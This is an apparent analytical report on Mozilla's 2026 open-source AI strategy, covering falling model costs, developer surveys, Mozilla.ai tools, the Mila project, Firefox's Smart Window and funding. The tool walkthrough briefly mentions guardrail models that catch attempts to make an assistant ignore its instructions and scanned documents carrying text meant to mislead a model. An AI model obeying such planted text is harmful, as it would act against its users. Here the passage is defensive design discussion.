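The clinic's comparison will soon be out of date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to get each score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well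 for 0.04 cents a question.

At that rate, a model as good as Sol would cost $0.18 per million tokens a year from now, less than the clinic's card costs even when it runs constantly. Buying hardware based on today's prices is therefore risky. Waiting a year costs a clinic at most the $750 it would have paid for Sol, which is what it would spend on three weeks' rent if it hosted its own model.

Pinterest's saving also looks less remarkable given this trend. With prices falling 13-fold a year, a company that kept switching to the cheapest closed model of the same quality would cut its costs by 90% in about eleven months. However, Pinterest's cost advantage over comparable closed models had not shrunk by the later earnings call, presumably because open models were also getting cheaper to run.

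Owners benefit from much of the decline, since they can download a better small model and run it on the card they already have. Qwen 3.8 27B made every 96-gigabyte card more useful on the day it came out. But owners miss the savings that come from newer chips and from hosting firms keeping their chips busier.

The 13-fold figure is an average of very different rates. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a level of performance, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Searching ten pages of notes doesn't require a recent breakthrough, so the clinic should expect a rate closer to the slower one. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found yearly declines of about 3-fold on one maths benchmark and 24-fold on another. It also cites earlier work by Epoch AI that found declines ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

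Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. In the comments on their article, one reader noted that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the price decline. Another thought the cost of finished work would fall much more slowly, because it includes retries and paying someone to check the result. In the clinic, for example, a doctor still has to open the page and read the kidney result.

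In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that the trend is good news for closed companies and makes the threat from open models smaller than it looks. OpenAI does compete on price. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs 50%* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company released the two models in September at most half the price of their predecessors. But OpenAI may be competing on price partly because of open models, as Mozilla says it was in 2024.

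### Where open models get stuck

The best evidence on what holds developers back comes from a survey that the research firm SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones, so 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones.

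Among developers who used open models, 51% had one in production, compared with 63% among those who used closed models. Of all 1,494 developers, about 40% had an open model in production and 45% had a closed one. Open models are therefore slightly behind in production, despite their wide lead in use.

Several versions of these numbers are in circulation:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,494 | All the developers in the survey |
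| 954 | The professional developers whom SlashData sorted by company size; probably the "950+" in Mozilla's announcement |
| 51% | Users of open models, at companies of any size, who have one in production |
| 53% | The same share among professionals at companies with 2 to 50 people |

Business Standard (2026) gives a third total, more than 1,410 developers, and describes the 51% as a share of organisations. SlashData counted developers, several of whom could work for the same company.

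SlashData's survey found that developers try open models readily but then often fail to put them into service, or choose not to. That is nearly the opposite of the order Krikorian recommends. He told Turing Post that he couldn't "with an honest face" advise anyone to experiment with open source AI yet. He thinks a team should explore an idea with a closed API and consider open models once it knows what it is building. He compared this with Twitter, which began on a programming framework that was quick to work with and later moved parts of the site to faster software.

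Performance was among the difficulties that users of open models mentioned least, so model quality doesn't seem to be the reason. Users more often mentioned deployment and scaling, maintenance, and the work and cost of running infrastructure. According to Carey, developers who had given up on open models gave similar reasons. These answers support Krikorian if "developer experience" includes keeping a service running for years. They give less support to his post's goal of making it easier to start.

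The results by company size are more revealing:

| Professional developers with a model in production | Small businesses (2 to 50 people) | Large enterprises (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Users of open models | 53% | 57% |
| Users of closed models | 54% | 73% |

There is hardly any gap at small businesses. If open models were too hard to use, small businesses should struggle with them most, because they have the fewest specialists. SlashData infers from the flat line for open models that the barrier is immature tools and infrastructure, not skills or money. Large enterprises can hire experts, so they would otherwise do much better with open models than small businesses do.

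That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because large enterprises also have requirements that a small business can skip. Their lawyers want a contract that guarantees a level of service, their security staff want to know who fixes a vulnerability and how soon, and their auditors want documents. A closed developer can sell all of this with the model, while the makers of a free download usually promise nothing. The survey can't distinguish the effect of these requirements from the effect of poor tools. Large companies may also attempt harder projects, which would hide any benefit from their greater skills.

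Krikorian's newsletter, *Owners, Not Renters*, published a rougher measure of the same problem in 2026, scoring the open stack 3.2 out of 5 for maturity and 2.3 for enterprise readiness. AI agents did the scoring. An agent can check whether a project has documentation, recent releases and a security policy, but it can't easily find out whether the software ran reliably for a year in a hospital or whether anyone provided support when it failed. Another agent, or a different set of instructions, might well have produced slightly different scores. The lower score for enterprise readiness is still believable because it matches what SlashData found at large companies.

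Liability is harder to fix with software. EMARKETER warns in *Pinterest slashes AI costs 90% by rebuilding open models in-house* that once a company alters a model, the AI provider is no longer responsible for its security and reliability. Suppliers of closed models usually cap what they will pay when something goes wrong, and the clinic still answers to its patients, but a contract does give the clinic someone to call and perhaps someone to sue. The Linux Foundation (2025) found that many organisations expect enterprise-level reliability and support from open source while underinvesting in security and governance.

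Skills matter as well, but organisations can buy them. According to Carey's description of Mozilla's report, companies reach production far more often when they work with a vendor than when they build alone. Vendors bring experienced engineers and usually a contract, so the finding doesn't show which makes the difference. For large organisations, contracts and support probably matter at least as much as ease of use. A company that sold support for open models, as Red Hat does for Linux, would help them more than a simpler API would.

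## What has Mozilla built to make open AI easier to use?

By December 2026, Mozilla had released a working set of developer tools and was running a marketplace for training data. Its most ambitious project, an AI system that an organisation can install and run itself, was still in development. Krikorian's January post set out five plans for the year:

| Plan for 2026 | What existed by December | Evidence of use |
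|---|---|---|
| Make open AI easier than closed AI | Mozilla.ai's tools, including any-llm, any-guardrail, mcpd, llamafile and Otari | Wide interest in llamafile; little on the others |
| Shift the economics of data | The Mozilla Data Collective's marketplace | It distributes a well-known speech collection; payments to contributors are unclear |
| Learn from real deployments | A project with the Canadian institute Mila, announced in September | None yet, as there seems to be nothing to install |
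| Invest in the ecosystem | Mozilla Ventures' investments and the Foundation's grants | More than 50 startups since the fund began |
| Show up for the community | A newsletter, a developer survey and the July report | 1,494 developers answered the survey |

The tools and the Mila project matter most to Krikorian's argument, because he blames open AI's weakness on how hard it is to use. His plans don't mention the AI assistant that Mozilla has been adding to Firefox, although the browser has over 200 million users and could reach far more people than any developer tool.

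### One question through Mozilla.ai's tools

Krikorian called the planned tools any-suite. Mozilla.ai now groups any-llm, any-guardrail and mcpd under the name "Choice-first Stack" and offers Otari as a separate product. Suppose the clinic's programmer uses all four, and a doctor asks when a patient last had a kidney test:

1. The assistant sends the question to any-guardrail, which passes it to a guardrail model. This is usually a small model trained to spot trouble, such as an attempt to make the assistant ignore its instructions.
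2. The assistant needs the patient's file, so it turns to mcpd. This tool manages MCP servers, the small programs that connect AI applications to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. One of them searches the files and returns ten pages.
3. any-guardrail checks the pages as well, because a scanned letter could contain text meant to mislead the model.
4. any-llm puts the question and the pages into the format that the model's supplier expects.
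5. Otari checks the request against the clinic's budget, picks a supplier and sends it on.
6. The answer comes back, and any-guardrail checks it before the doctor sees it.

The programmer still has to write the code that joins these steps, but each tool saves some work. Suppliers' APIs differ in small ways, such as how they report errors or count tokens. With any-llm, the programmer can move from GPT-6.2 Sol to an open model at a hosting firm by changing a setting, and rerun the clinic's test questions. any-guardrail does the same for guardrail models, whose formats also differ.

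Krikorian wanted getting started with open AI to "feel as simple as making a single API call". Mozilla's any-llm makes it that simple when a hosting firm runs the model, but it was already nearly that simple for developers. Many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, and an older open source library, LiteLLM, does much the same job as any-llm.

Otari's budgets may be more useful to the clinic, whose 200 questions a day cost about $3 with Sol. If a faulty script sent the same question 20,000 times overnight, the bill would be $300, nearly five months' normal spending. A daily limit of $5 would stop the script after 333 questions.

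Routing can save money too. A question that costs 1.5 cents with Sol costs less than a tenth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model. If the clinic sent four-fifths of its questions to Luna and the harder ones to Sol, its monthly bill would fall from $62.50 to about $15.

Both of those models are closed. Mozilla's tools make closed AI cheaper and easier to use as well, and any-llm makes it just as simple to switch from an open model to Claude as from Claude to an open model. The post's heading for this work was "Make open AI easier than closed", but the tools support both equally. This is consistent with Krikorian's advice to explore an idea with a closed API and consider open models later, and with O'Reilly's case for replaceable parts. Whether the tools increase the use of open models depends on which way developers switch, and there is no good data on that yet.

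Mozilla describes Mozilla.ai's products collectively as tools "you can own, not rent," and this is accurate about the tools themselves. The clinic can run Otari on its own machines and keep its routing rules and budgets even if it rents every model behind Otari.

The post also promised tools for evaluation, memory and orchestration (coordinating several steps or agents). For memory, Mozilla.ai has cq, a shared store of knowledge that agents consult before they act. If one agent learns that the clinic's laboratory changed its test codes in March, the others can look this up instead of making the same mistake. For orchestration, it has Octonous, which lets office workers describe a task and then works on it across their connected applications. Evaluation seems to be the main gap, since Lumigator, Mozilla.ai's earlier tool for comparing models, is missing from the company's current product menu.

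### A model in one file

Someone who wants to run a model usually has to get the weights and a program to run them, then make the two work on their particular computer. Mozilla's llamafile packs the weights and the program into a single file that runs without installation. Windows can't run programs larger than 4 gigabytes, so larger models on Windows need a separate file for the weights.

The abstract of Krikorian's SoCal Linux Expo talk lists making small, specialised models easy to self-host among Mozilla's efforts. The clearest example is llamafile, which packages a model as a single file. Qwen 3.8 27B would take up about 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it would fit on a good laptop. The clinic could keep such a file as a backup in case its supplier withdrew a model, and a programmer could test it in an afternoon. A related tool, encoderfile, packages encoders, which are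 models that sort or search text rather than write it, and the clinic could use one to find the right ten pages.

llamafile is better suited to one person than to twenty doctors asking questions at once, for whom the clinic would want serving software such as vLLM. It is also the only one of these tools with clear signs of a large following. More than 20,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it by 2025, but a star is a bookmark and says little about regular use.

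Developers who use open models told SlashData that they struggled most with deployment, scaling and maintenance. Mozilla's tools serve other purposes, so wider adoption would not solve these problems. any-llm makes it easier to connect to a model that someone else is running, and llamafile makes it easier to try one out, but neither keeps a server running over the long term or provides support when it fails.

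### Why Mozilla turned to the harness

In the January post, Krikorian treated the harness as one of many parts that developers needed to fit together. By July, Mozilla was calling it the most important layer and saying that changing it "can affect performance more than switching the model itself".

Krikorian told Tech Policy Press that a harness is little more than a loop around a model. Suppose the clinic wants an agent to identify a blood test missing from a 600-page record and book it. The harness sends the model the task, and the model responds with a search for past tests. The harness runs the search, returns the results to the model for the next step, and repeats this process until the job is finished. The harness also controls how many pages the model receives at once, whether to retry a failed search, and whether the agent may make the booking without human approval. Two clinics using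 the same model with different harnesses could therefore get quite different results.

Krikorian thinks this accounts for some of the progress that people credit to models. He suggested that part of the improvement in Anthropic's Mythos came from letting the model run for a very long time, though he thought it would be unfair to call Mythos just a harness.

His figure of 10 to 20% better coding results from the same model is harder to check. He mentioned three harnesses, Cursor, OpenCode and Terminus, but no benchmark. Terminal-Bench's developers built Terminus as a simple, neutral harness for testing models, so he may have had that benchmark's results in mind. He also didn't say what he was comparing the harnesses with, or whether he meant a percentage of the score or percentage points.

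In Mozilla's July report, the best open model completed 67.9% of the jobs in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and GPT-5.5 completed 83.4%. Raising the open model's score by 10 to 20% would take it to between 75% and 81%, while adding 10 to 20 percentage points would take it to between 78% and 88%, possibly ahead of GPT-5.5. But the open model was tested with some harness, so its score may already include part of the gain. GPT-5.5 can use a better harness too. An improved harness helps open models catch up only if it helps them more than it helps their rivals, or if it makes them good enough for the job.

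The harness also suits Mozilla's budget, and Mozilla has long experience with similar software, the web browser. A browser controls what a website can access, what it can store and whether it can use the camera, and a harness sets similar limits on an AI model.

Shared protocols would make it easier to change harnesses. Krikorian imagines a newspaper that offers its subscribers an MCP server so their assistants can read the articles they have paid for. A subscriber could then switch assistants and keep the same access. He admits that mixing open and closed parts creates new difficulties. If the clinic's agent books the wrong test, the fault could lie in the model, the search program or the harness, and Krikorian says he doesn't know how responsibility would work.

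### Approving 93% of requests

Mozilla's other reason for concentrating on the harness is control. Many agents ask for permission before acting, and Mozilla warned in its July announcement that users approve these requests "up to 93% of the time". Mozilla blamed "consent fatigue", the habit of clicking yes without reading.

The announcement gives no source for the number, and "up to" suggests it is the highest of several. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and five are harmful. A careful user would approve only the other 95. Someone who approved 93 at random would probably let four or five harmful ones through. Their approval rates are almost the same, so a better test would measure how many harmful requests people catch.

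The warning is still plausible, since people often dismiss cookie banners without reading them, and it applies to Mozilla's own products. Mozilla.ai advertises that Octonous users can review and approve each action before it runs. This protects users less than it appears to if they approve nearly everything.

Limiting what an agent can do in the first place is more dependable. Krikorian has set up his own agent so that it can't send email. The clinic's programmer could let the assistant search records but not change them, so that even if a tired doctor approved a deletion, the software couldn't carry it out.

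### Who gets paid for data?

Krikorian's second plan is the Mozilla Data Collective. His post described it as a marketplace for properly licensed, clearly sourced data, where contributors have a say in how others use their data and share in its economic value.

The Collective's best-known offering is Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings that Mozilla started in 2017. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences in well over 100 languages, and other volunteers check the recordings. Developers use the recordings to train speech recognition software. The collection has been especially helpful for languages that large companies neglect.

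Common Voice fits the first half of Krikorian's promise better than the second, because the volunteers agreed to contribute but receive no payment. Mozilla has released the recordings under CC0, a legal tool that gives up nearly all rights over a work, so a company can build a profitable product from them without paying anyone. For a language with few speakers, that may be worthwhile. A clinic in Wales could get dictation software that understands its patients, and the patients might value that more than a small fee.

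For other datasets, suppliers can choose more restrictive terms. It is unclear how much money suppliers have received so far, and individuals would probably earn little. For example, if 2,000 people recorded their language and a company paid $50,000 for a licence, an equal split would give each person $25 before the marketplace's costs were deducted. An archive or broadcaster that owns a large collection has a better chance of earning a worthwhile amount.

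A marketplace that makes data licensing easier can also benefit closed companies, as the developer tools can. Both OpenAI and a university can use it, but OpenAI can pay more. Licences may also make full openness harder, because a supplier that allows training may forbid the developer to share the data. Open developers could still describe the data, which is all the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, but others would need their own licence to rebuild the model.

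### The project with Mila

Mozilla's work with Mila, a Montréal institute with nearly 2,000 researchers and professionals, comes closest to solving the problem that stops developers from putting open models into production. The two became partners in March 2026 and announced a larger initiative on 17 September. Mozilla said the goal was to "make owning your AI as easy as renting it".

The announcement also revised Krikorian's diagnosis. In January he had emphasised how hard it was to start with open AI. Now Mozilla wrote that "using open source models was never the hard part", and that the difficulty lay in turning a raw model into something that a hospital or a small business could run securely and reliably. This agrees much better with what developers had told SlashData. (Mozilla backed it up by saying that only 53% of teams ever reach production, but in the survey that figure is for developers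 at small businesses who already had an open model in production.)

Mila and Mozilla are building two things. One is an open standard, which they will publish as "interface contracts" that specify exactly what a component must accept and return. A contract for the clinic's search component might require it to accept a question and a user's identity, and to return only pages that user may read. If a better search program followed the same contract, the clinic could install it without rewriting the rest of the assistant.

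The other is a reference implementation, a working version that shows how to apply the standard. An organisation could install it on its own or rented machines, choose a model and connect its own data. Access control would be built in. Mozilla gives the example of a small manufacturer whose staff could search manuals and past project files, draft reports and get help with code, without sending the documents to an outside company.

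Mila leads the technical work and coordination, while Mozilla contributes expertise and money:

| Supporter | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Mozilla | C$5 million to start the project |
| Hypertec, a Montréal computing company | C$1 million in the first year, to speed up the first Canadian deployments on its hardware |
| Canadian government | "Tens of millions" for Mila, with the final amount still under negotiation in September |

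*Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* (McLauchlan, 2026) gives the currency as Canadian dollars. Assuming C$200,000 a year per engineer, Mozilla's share would pay 25 engineers for one year. That team would be reasonable for joining existing programs together, but small for supporting hospitals and businesses across a country.

The government's money could make a much bigger difference. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, confirmed that Mila is negotiating new federal funding, but Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters "I'm not going to give you the final number yet", according to McLauchlan's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026). The funding is for Mila's wider job of advancing open source AI under the national strategy, so the project with Mozilla may get only part of it.

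Other countries besides Canada also want more control. According to Mozilla's July announcement, 47 countries restrict foreign processing for critical work. But even if a government pays for an open system, its hospitals may not choose it, and ministers' priorities can change before the software is ready.

In the six months before the announcement, Mila and Mozilla designed the architecture, decided which open source components belonged in each layer and tested that the whole system worked. They expected to publish working technical standards by mid-March 2027. The project isn't late, but neither the standards nor the installable version seems to have come out by early December.

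### What the Mila system could save

Mozilla says the system will lower costs because companies won't pay a commercial provider for every request. It is unlikely to save the clinic money, because renting a card would still cost 17 times as much as Sol even if the system did all the engineer's work.

A larger organisation could benefit more. Without the engineer, its break-even point against Sol would fall from about 1.7 billion tokens a month to 445 million, if one card can handle the work. A hospital group that uses a billion tokens a month could then save money by self-hosting instead of losing it. In practice the saving would be smaller, since someone would still have to install updates and deal with failures.

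Hypertec may be important because it makes money from hardware, which gives it a commercial reason to help customers install the system and keep it running. If it also offered support contracts, it would start to fill the role that Red Hat had with Linux.

The standard will matter only if other developers adopt it. They already have a format for sending requests to models, OpenAI's, which spread because so many programs used it. Mila and Mozilla have a better chance with parts that have no common format yet, such as permissions and memory. Even there, developers will want to see working products before spending time on compatibility, so the reference implementation probably needs to succeed first.

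### Firefox's Smart Window

Mozilla's AI product for the general public is Smart Window, first announced as "AI Window". It is a third kind of Firefox window, alongside the ordinary and private ones, and people have to turn it on. Sneddon reported in September that it was available in the United States, Canada and France (*Firefox 155 brings Smart Window to US, fixes Linux sleep bug*, 2026). Linuxiac reported that it was still in beta later that month (*Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant*, 2026).

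An assistant appears in a panel beside the web page. With the user's permission, it can use open tabs and browsing history, so someone comparing six physiotherapists can ask which ones open on Saturdays without copying anything into a chatbot. It also builds "memories" from past browsing. For questions that need current information, it uses a search engine from the company Exa, which crawls more than 500 billion web addresses, as Fast Company Middle East reports. The assistant shows its sources so users can check them.

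Early impressions vary. Rudra (2026), in *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI*, found the assistant useful for summarising pages and asking follow-up questions. The education writer Stephen Downes reports in *Mozilla and Mistral* (2026) that it gave the wrong answer when he asked who had written the page he was looking at. This was only one test, but the question was easy.

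The beta started with Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. On 16 September, Mozilla and the French company Mistral announced that they were adding Mistral Small 4, an open-weight model with 119 billion parameters. According to Rudra, it replaced OpenAI's model as the "Personalized" option. Mozilla said it chose the model partly for its performance in several languages. The partners introduced it together with support for French, and Mistral expects the United Kingdom and Germany to follow.

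Mistral's first argument for the deal is that "open technology needs open distribution". Chrome's victory over Firefox supports this. Mistral has no browser or phone operating system, and Firefox lets it reach people who would never download a model. That audience is much smaller than Google's, because Firefox has about 3% of browsing worldwide and Smart Window is an optional beta in a few countries.

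Firefox also offers access to closed AI. Its sidebar lets people use the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat beside their web pages, according to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*. The first three come from the leading closed companies. Users can choose their supplier, but Mozilla is also making it easier to rent from the companies that Krikorian warns about.

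### Users who wanted no AI

Many Firefox users didn't want AI in the browser. Mozilla announced the AI Window amid complaints from users, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Unveils Opt-In ‘AI Window’ for Firefox Amid User Pushback*. The complaints grew when Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation and spoke about bringing AI into the browser. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) calls the reaction "a gut punch" and says he deserved it.

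He responded by speeding up work on a set of AI controls, also known as the kill switch. One setting blocks all of Firefox's current and future AI features, along with the pop-ups that advertise them. People can also turn individual features on or off, including translation, suggested tab groups and descriptions of images in PDF files.

In the following months, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. Enzor-DeMeo summed this up as "Almost nobody used it," but 1% of over 200 million users is more than 2 million people. The figure probably understates the opposition, because most people rarely change their settings and some of the angriest users may have left. Others had no reason to use the switch, since Smart Window stays off until they turn it on. Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a Pew survey in which 59% of American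 adults weren't confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

His figures suggest that most users tolerate AI features they can ignore. People were more likely to turn off features that resembled generative AI, which produces new text or images, than to turn off translation.

Alex Kontos, who develops the Firefox-based browser Waterfox, argues in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs* (2026) that sending people's browsing data to third parties is an inherent privacy risk. He says he won't build language models into Waterfox, and he had also warned about the privacy policy for Mozilla's work with Mistral. But he disagrees strongly with users who want software made without any help from AI. He points out that language models found more than 423 security bugs in Firefox, which volunteers then fixed, and that refusing those fixes would leave people less safe.

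Smart Window is optional, and by default Mozilla doesn't save conversations on its servers. Partners such as Mistral agree by contract not to retain any data. But the feature does collect and process information about browsing activity, according to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, and someone who chose Firefox for privacy may reasonably dislike that.

This protection is weaker than Signal's, which Krikorian treats as the standard. Someone who uses Mistral through Smart Window has to trust that a company which can read her question will delete it afterwards.

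### Does a hosted Mistral model make anyone an owner?

Smart Window users own very little of the AI they use. They can't modify the models, and Mozilla decides which ones to offer, as when it replaced OpenAI with Mistral. They are still somewhat better off than subscribers to a closed assistant. They can switch models in the same window, and Linuxiac describes the assistant's memories as local, so what it has learned about them should stay on their computers when they switch. This reduces the lock-in that a long history with one assistant creates.

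Because Mistral's weights are open, she could also look for another company that hosts the model, or download it herself, if Mozilla dropped it. At half a byte per parameter, the model needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, which fits on the 96-gigabyte card that the clinic considered. Few people would buy such a card for help with their browsing, but a hosting firm could run the model for many customers at once.

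Mistral also presents the partnership as putting "sovereign AI in everyone's hands". That description would be fair for a French clinic that runs Mistral Small 4 on its own machines. It is a stretch for a French person using Smart Window, who has a French model and a choice of suppliers but is still renting, because an American organisation chooses the models and can withdraw the service.

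## How does the strategy support Surman's alliance, and can Mozilla pay for it?

Surman's "rebel alliance" has no member list or budget of its own, and Krikorian's post is the closest thing it has to a work plan. Mozilla can afford its share of that plan, roughly $130 million in 2026, as long as Google keeps paying to be the default search engine in Firefox.

### Who is in the alliance?

In a November 2025 post on Mozilla's blog, Surman called the tens of thousands of people who had helped to build Firefox "a rebel alliance of sorts" and said that another was gathering to change the direction of AI. He used the phrase again in his CNBC interview on 27 January 2026. "It's super corny, but people totally get it," he said, according to PYMNTS. eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy* describes the alliance as a "loose coalition".

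The annual report published the same day has the widest definition. Mozilla lists open source developers, responsible tech startups, public-interest technologists and "Anyone building AI that gives users agency, choice, and trust." The last category is broad enough that an engineer at Anthropic might well think it includes her.

Mozilla also names thirteen "rebels" in the report, all of whom already had ties to Mozilla. Six work for Mozilla organisations, two are Mozilla volunteers and five founded startups that Mozilla Ventures has backed. The page is an illustration, not a membership list, but it includes nobody from a government, a university or an AI developer that Mozilla hasn't funded.

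Members don't have to commit to anything. In Surman's post and the annual report, Mozilla sets no conditions for joining, doesn't say who speaks for the alliance and doesn't ask members to use each other's software. It invites developers, investors, policymakers, teachers and anyone "who cares about where the internet goes next".

This openness costs little, and Firefox's volunteers had no formal alliance either. But they all worked on one program, with rules for accepting changes and dates for releases. The AI alliance has no common product, so if two of its startups choose incompatible ways of storing an agent's memory, nobody has the authority to choose between them.

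Mozilla doesn't expect to write most of the alternative to the big AI companies itself, and it seems comfortable with that. It wants to introduce the people who will write it to one another, and to fund some of them. Its strategy for 2026 to 2028 goes back to the project's early mission statement, which promised to "function as a switchboard" connecting thousands of contributors (Mozilla, 2025).

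### What Krikorian's post adds

Krikorian's post appeared seven weeks after Surman's and doesn't mention the alliance, although he plainly had Surman's text in mind. Surman wrote that the allies "may not all use the same words", but that a rebel alliance was gathering. Krikorian wrote that not everyone "uses the same language", but that "something like a shared purpose is emerging". Both then say that Mozilla sees itself as part of it. Krikorian also doesn't name OpenAI or Anthropic, referring only to "the biggest labs" and "the largest platforms".

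Krikorian's main contribution is a narrower diagnosis than Surman's. In November, Surman complained of low-quality AI content, social and economic risks, and the concentration of power. A teacher and a chip designer could agree with all of this and still not know what to do. Krikorian says that developers choose closed AI because it is easier, and that engineers can fix this. He then divides the work among the four layers of his open stack, so that a startup can see which gap it is filling.

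The post also implies that if openness wins only when it becomes "the better deal", Mozilla should invest in companies that make the open choice cheaper, more capable or easier. Krikorian instead writes that Mozilla Ventures invests in open source AI companies that align with Mozilla's principles, which is closer to the test the fund already uses. The fund formally considers the Mozilla Manifesto in each decision, and it has developed side letters, short agreements alongside the main investment contract, to align with founders.

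A company can pass the values test and fail the other one. Germ Network makes an encrypted messaging app, which fits Mozilla's views on privacy but does little to make open AI cheaper or easier to use. Skej, which makes an AI assistant for scheduling meetings, also sits outside the four layers. Other companies that Mozilla has backed are easier to place:

| Layer | Company | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
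| Developer interfaces | Jozu | Packages models so that teams can move and deploy them |
| | Union | Runs data and AI jobs that have many steps |
| | Trail | Helps companies document their AI systems and check them against regulations |
| Data | Koodos | Lets people carry their own data from one app to another |
| | Roseman | Lets organisations analyse combined data without showing it to each other |
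| Models | Oumi | An open platform for training, tuning and testing models |
| | Hugging Face | The best-known site for sharing models and datasets |
| Compute | Flower | Software for training one model across many separate machines |

The placing is approximate because several of these companies work in more than one layer. A company also doesn't need Mozilla's money to be an ally. Nous Research makes the Hermes software that runs Krikorian's own agent, but the strategy document names Flower, Oumi and Hugging Face and doesn't mention Nous.

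Compute is the thinnest layer, and even Flower only partly belongs there. Its speciality is federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without pooling their records. Suppose two clinics want a model that reads kidney results more accurately. Each clinic trains its own copy on its own patients and sends only the altered parameters to a coordinator. In the standard method, the coordinator averages them, giving more weight to the clinic with more records:

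new value = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *w* is the value a clinic got for one parameter and *n* is its number of records. If a clinic with 3,000 records gets 0.40 and one with 1,000 records gets 0.60, the new value is 0.45. The coordinator does this for every parameter and sends the new values back, and the clinics train again from those.

The method makes data much easier to use for training, because the records never leave the clinics. It helps less with the shortage of chips, because each clinic still needs hardware that can train the model, and sending billions of parameters over the internet is far slower than moving them inside a data centre. In its strategy, Mozilla planned to "aggressively explore" federated training and inference with Flower and to look for startups that use computing more efficiently. Both plans are sensible for an organisation that can't buy a data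 centre, but neither has yet produced anything that can compete with one.

In the models layer, Oumi and Hugging Face help people train and share models, but no company in the table trains any on the scale of Kimi K3. The alliance therefore relies on companies outside it, most of them Chinese, for its best models.

### The June 2025 strategy

Krikorian was not yet working for Mozilla when it drew up the strategy that his post puts into practice, though he sat on the Foundation's board. The strategy has three pillars:

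| Pillar | What Mozilla expects | Main plan |
|---|---|---|
| Open source AI for developers | Innovation will come from everywhere only if there is a strong open source alternative | Build up Mozilla.ai and invest in companies that complement it |
| Trusted AI products for consumers | Many people will choose products they trust and can control | Modernise Firefox and Thunderbird, and find new ways to earn money from them |
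| Public interest AI | Markets alone won't supply AI that countries and communities can govern | Work with governments, charities and communities, using projects such as Common Voice |

The January post covers nearly all of the first pillar and parts of the third, such as the data marketplace and the work with governments. It leaves out the second, which is where Mozilla has the most users. (How many is unclear. Mozilla counted 145 million monthly Firefox users in the strategy and about 200 million in the annual report seven months later. In the annual report it also describes Thunderbird's 20 million users as daily on one page and monthly on another.)

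In the strategy, Mozilla admits that it has a limited pool of people with AI experience and a "mixed track record" of turning ideas into results. It also calls itself "Slow" and says it had "yet to become a player in its own right in open source AI".

To measure progress it uses a "double bottom line", meaning that each organisation has to advance the mission and also succeed in the market. Compounding the yearly growth rates from 2025 gives the dollar amounts for 2028 in this table:

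| Measure | Starting point | Goal for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla organisations with a flagship AI product that advances the Manifesto | 40% | 100% |
| Products and programmes that openly document how they advance the Manifesto | 0% | 100% |
| Developers, fellows, supporters and other active contributors | Unknown | 10% growth a year |
| Revenue from outside search | About $90 million in 2025 | 20% growth a year, to about $156 million |
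| Organisations earning over $25 million a year from outside | 1 | At least 3 |
| Royalties and dividends paid to Mozilla.org | $24 million in 2025 | 10% growth a year, to about $32 million |

Only the contributor measure comes close to measuring the alliance's size, and Mozilla had no starting figure for it. Mozilla gives decentralising the industry as one of its two aims for the world, but no measure tracks whether control of AI is becoming less concentrated. Mozilla could therefore meet every goal in the table while OpenAI and Anthropic increased their market share.

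Mozilla has since changed the mission half. In June 2025 it wanted every Mozilla organisation to have a flagship AI product, and in November Surman wrote that all of them would be building AI that advances the Manifesto. By January, the goal in the annual report was for all products to offer "genuine choice", which could mean trustworthy AI or "no AI at all". Complaints from Firefox users in between probably contributed to the change. The January version also calls for more diverse revenue without giving a number, so it is harder to tell whether Mozilla has kept to the 20% target.

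### How much of the $1.4 billion is for AI?

Some reports after Surman's interview greatly overstated Mozilla's commitment. *Mozilla Bets $1.4 Billion on an AI 'Rebel Alliance'* (2026), by the Creati.ai editorial team, said Mozilla was "deploying its entire $1.4 billion reserve" to fund a coalition of startups and developers. eWeek reported more cautiously that Mozilla planned to use its reserves to support mission-driven AI projects.

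Mozilla invited the misunderstanding. In the annual report it writes of "focusing our ~$1.4B in reserves, our brand and our people power" on shifting the balance of power in AI. The spending plan further down the same page is much more modest:

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| About $1.4 billion | Reserves that Mozilla has built up over many years |
| About $650 million | Planned spending in 2026 by all the Mozilla organisations together |
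| About $520 million of that | Core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird (80%) |
| About $130 million of that | Expansion into trustworthy, open source AI (20%) |

The AI budget is therefore equal to about 9% of the reserves, and most of it needn't come from them. Mozilla's Firefox-related income was $658.5 million in 2024, roughly what the whole group plans to spend in 2026. The reserves have also been growing, from the $1.3 billion Mozilla reported in June 2025 to the roughly $1.4 billion it reported in January 2026. Mozilla says its assets have grown by $620 million since 2020.

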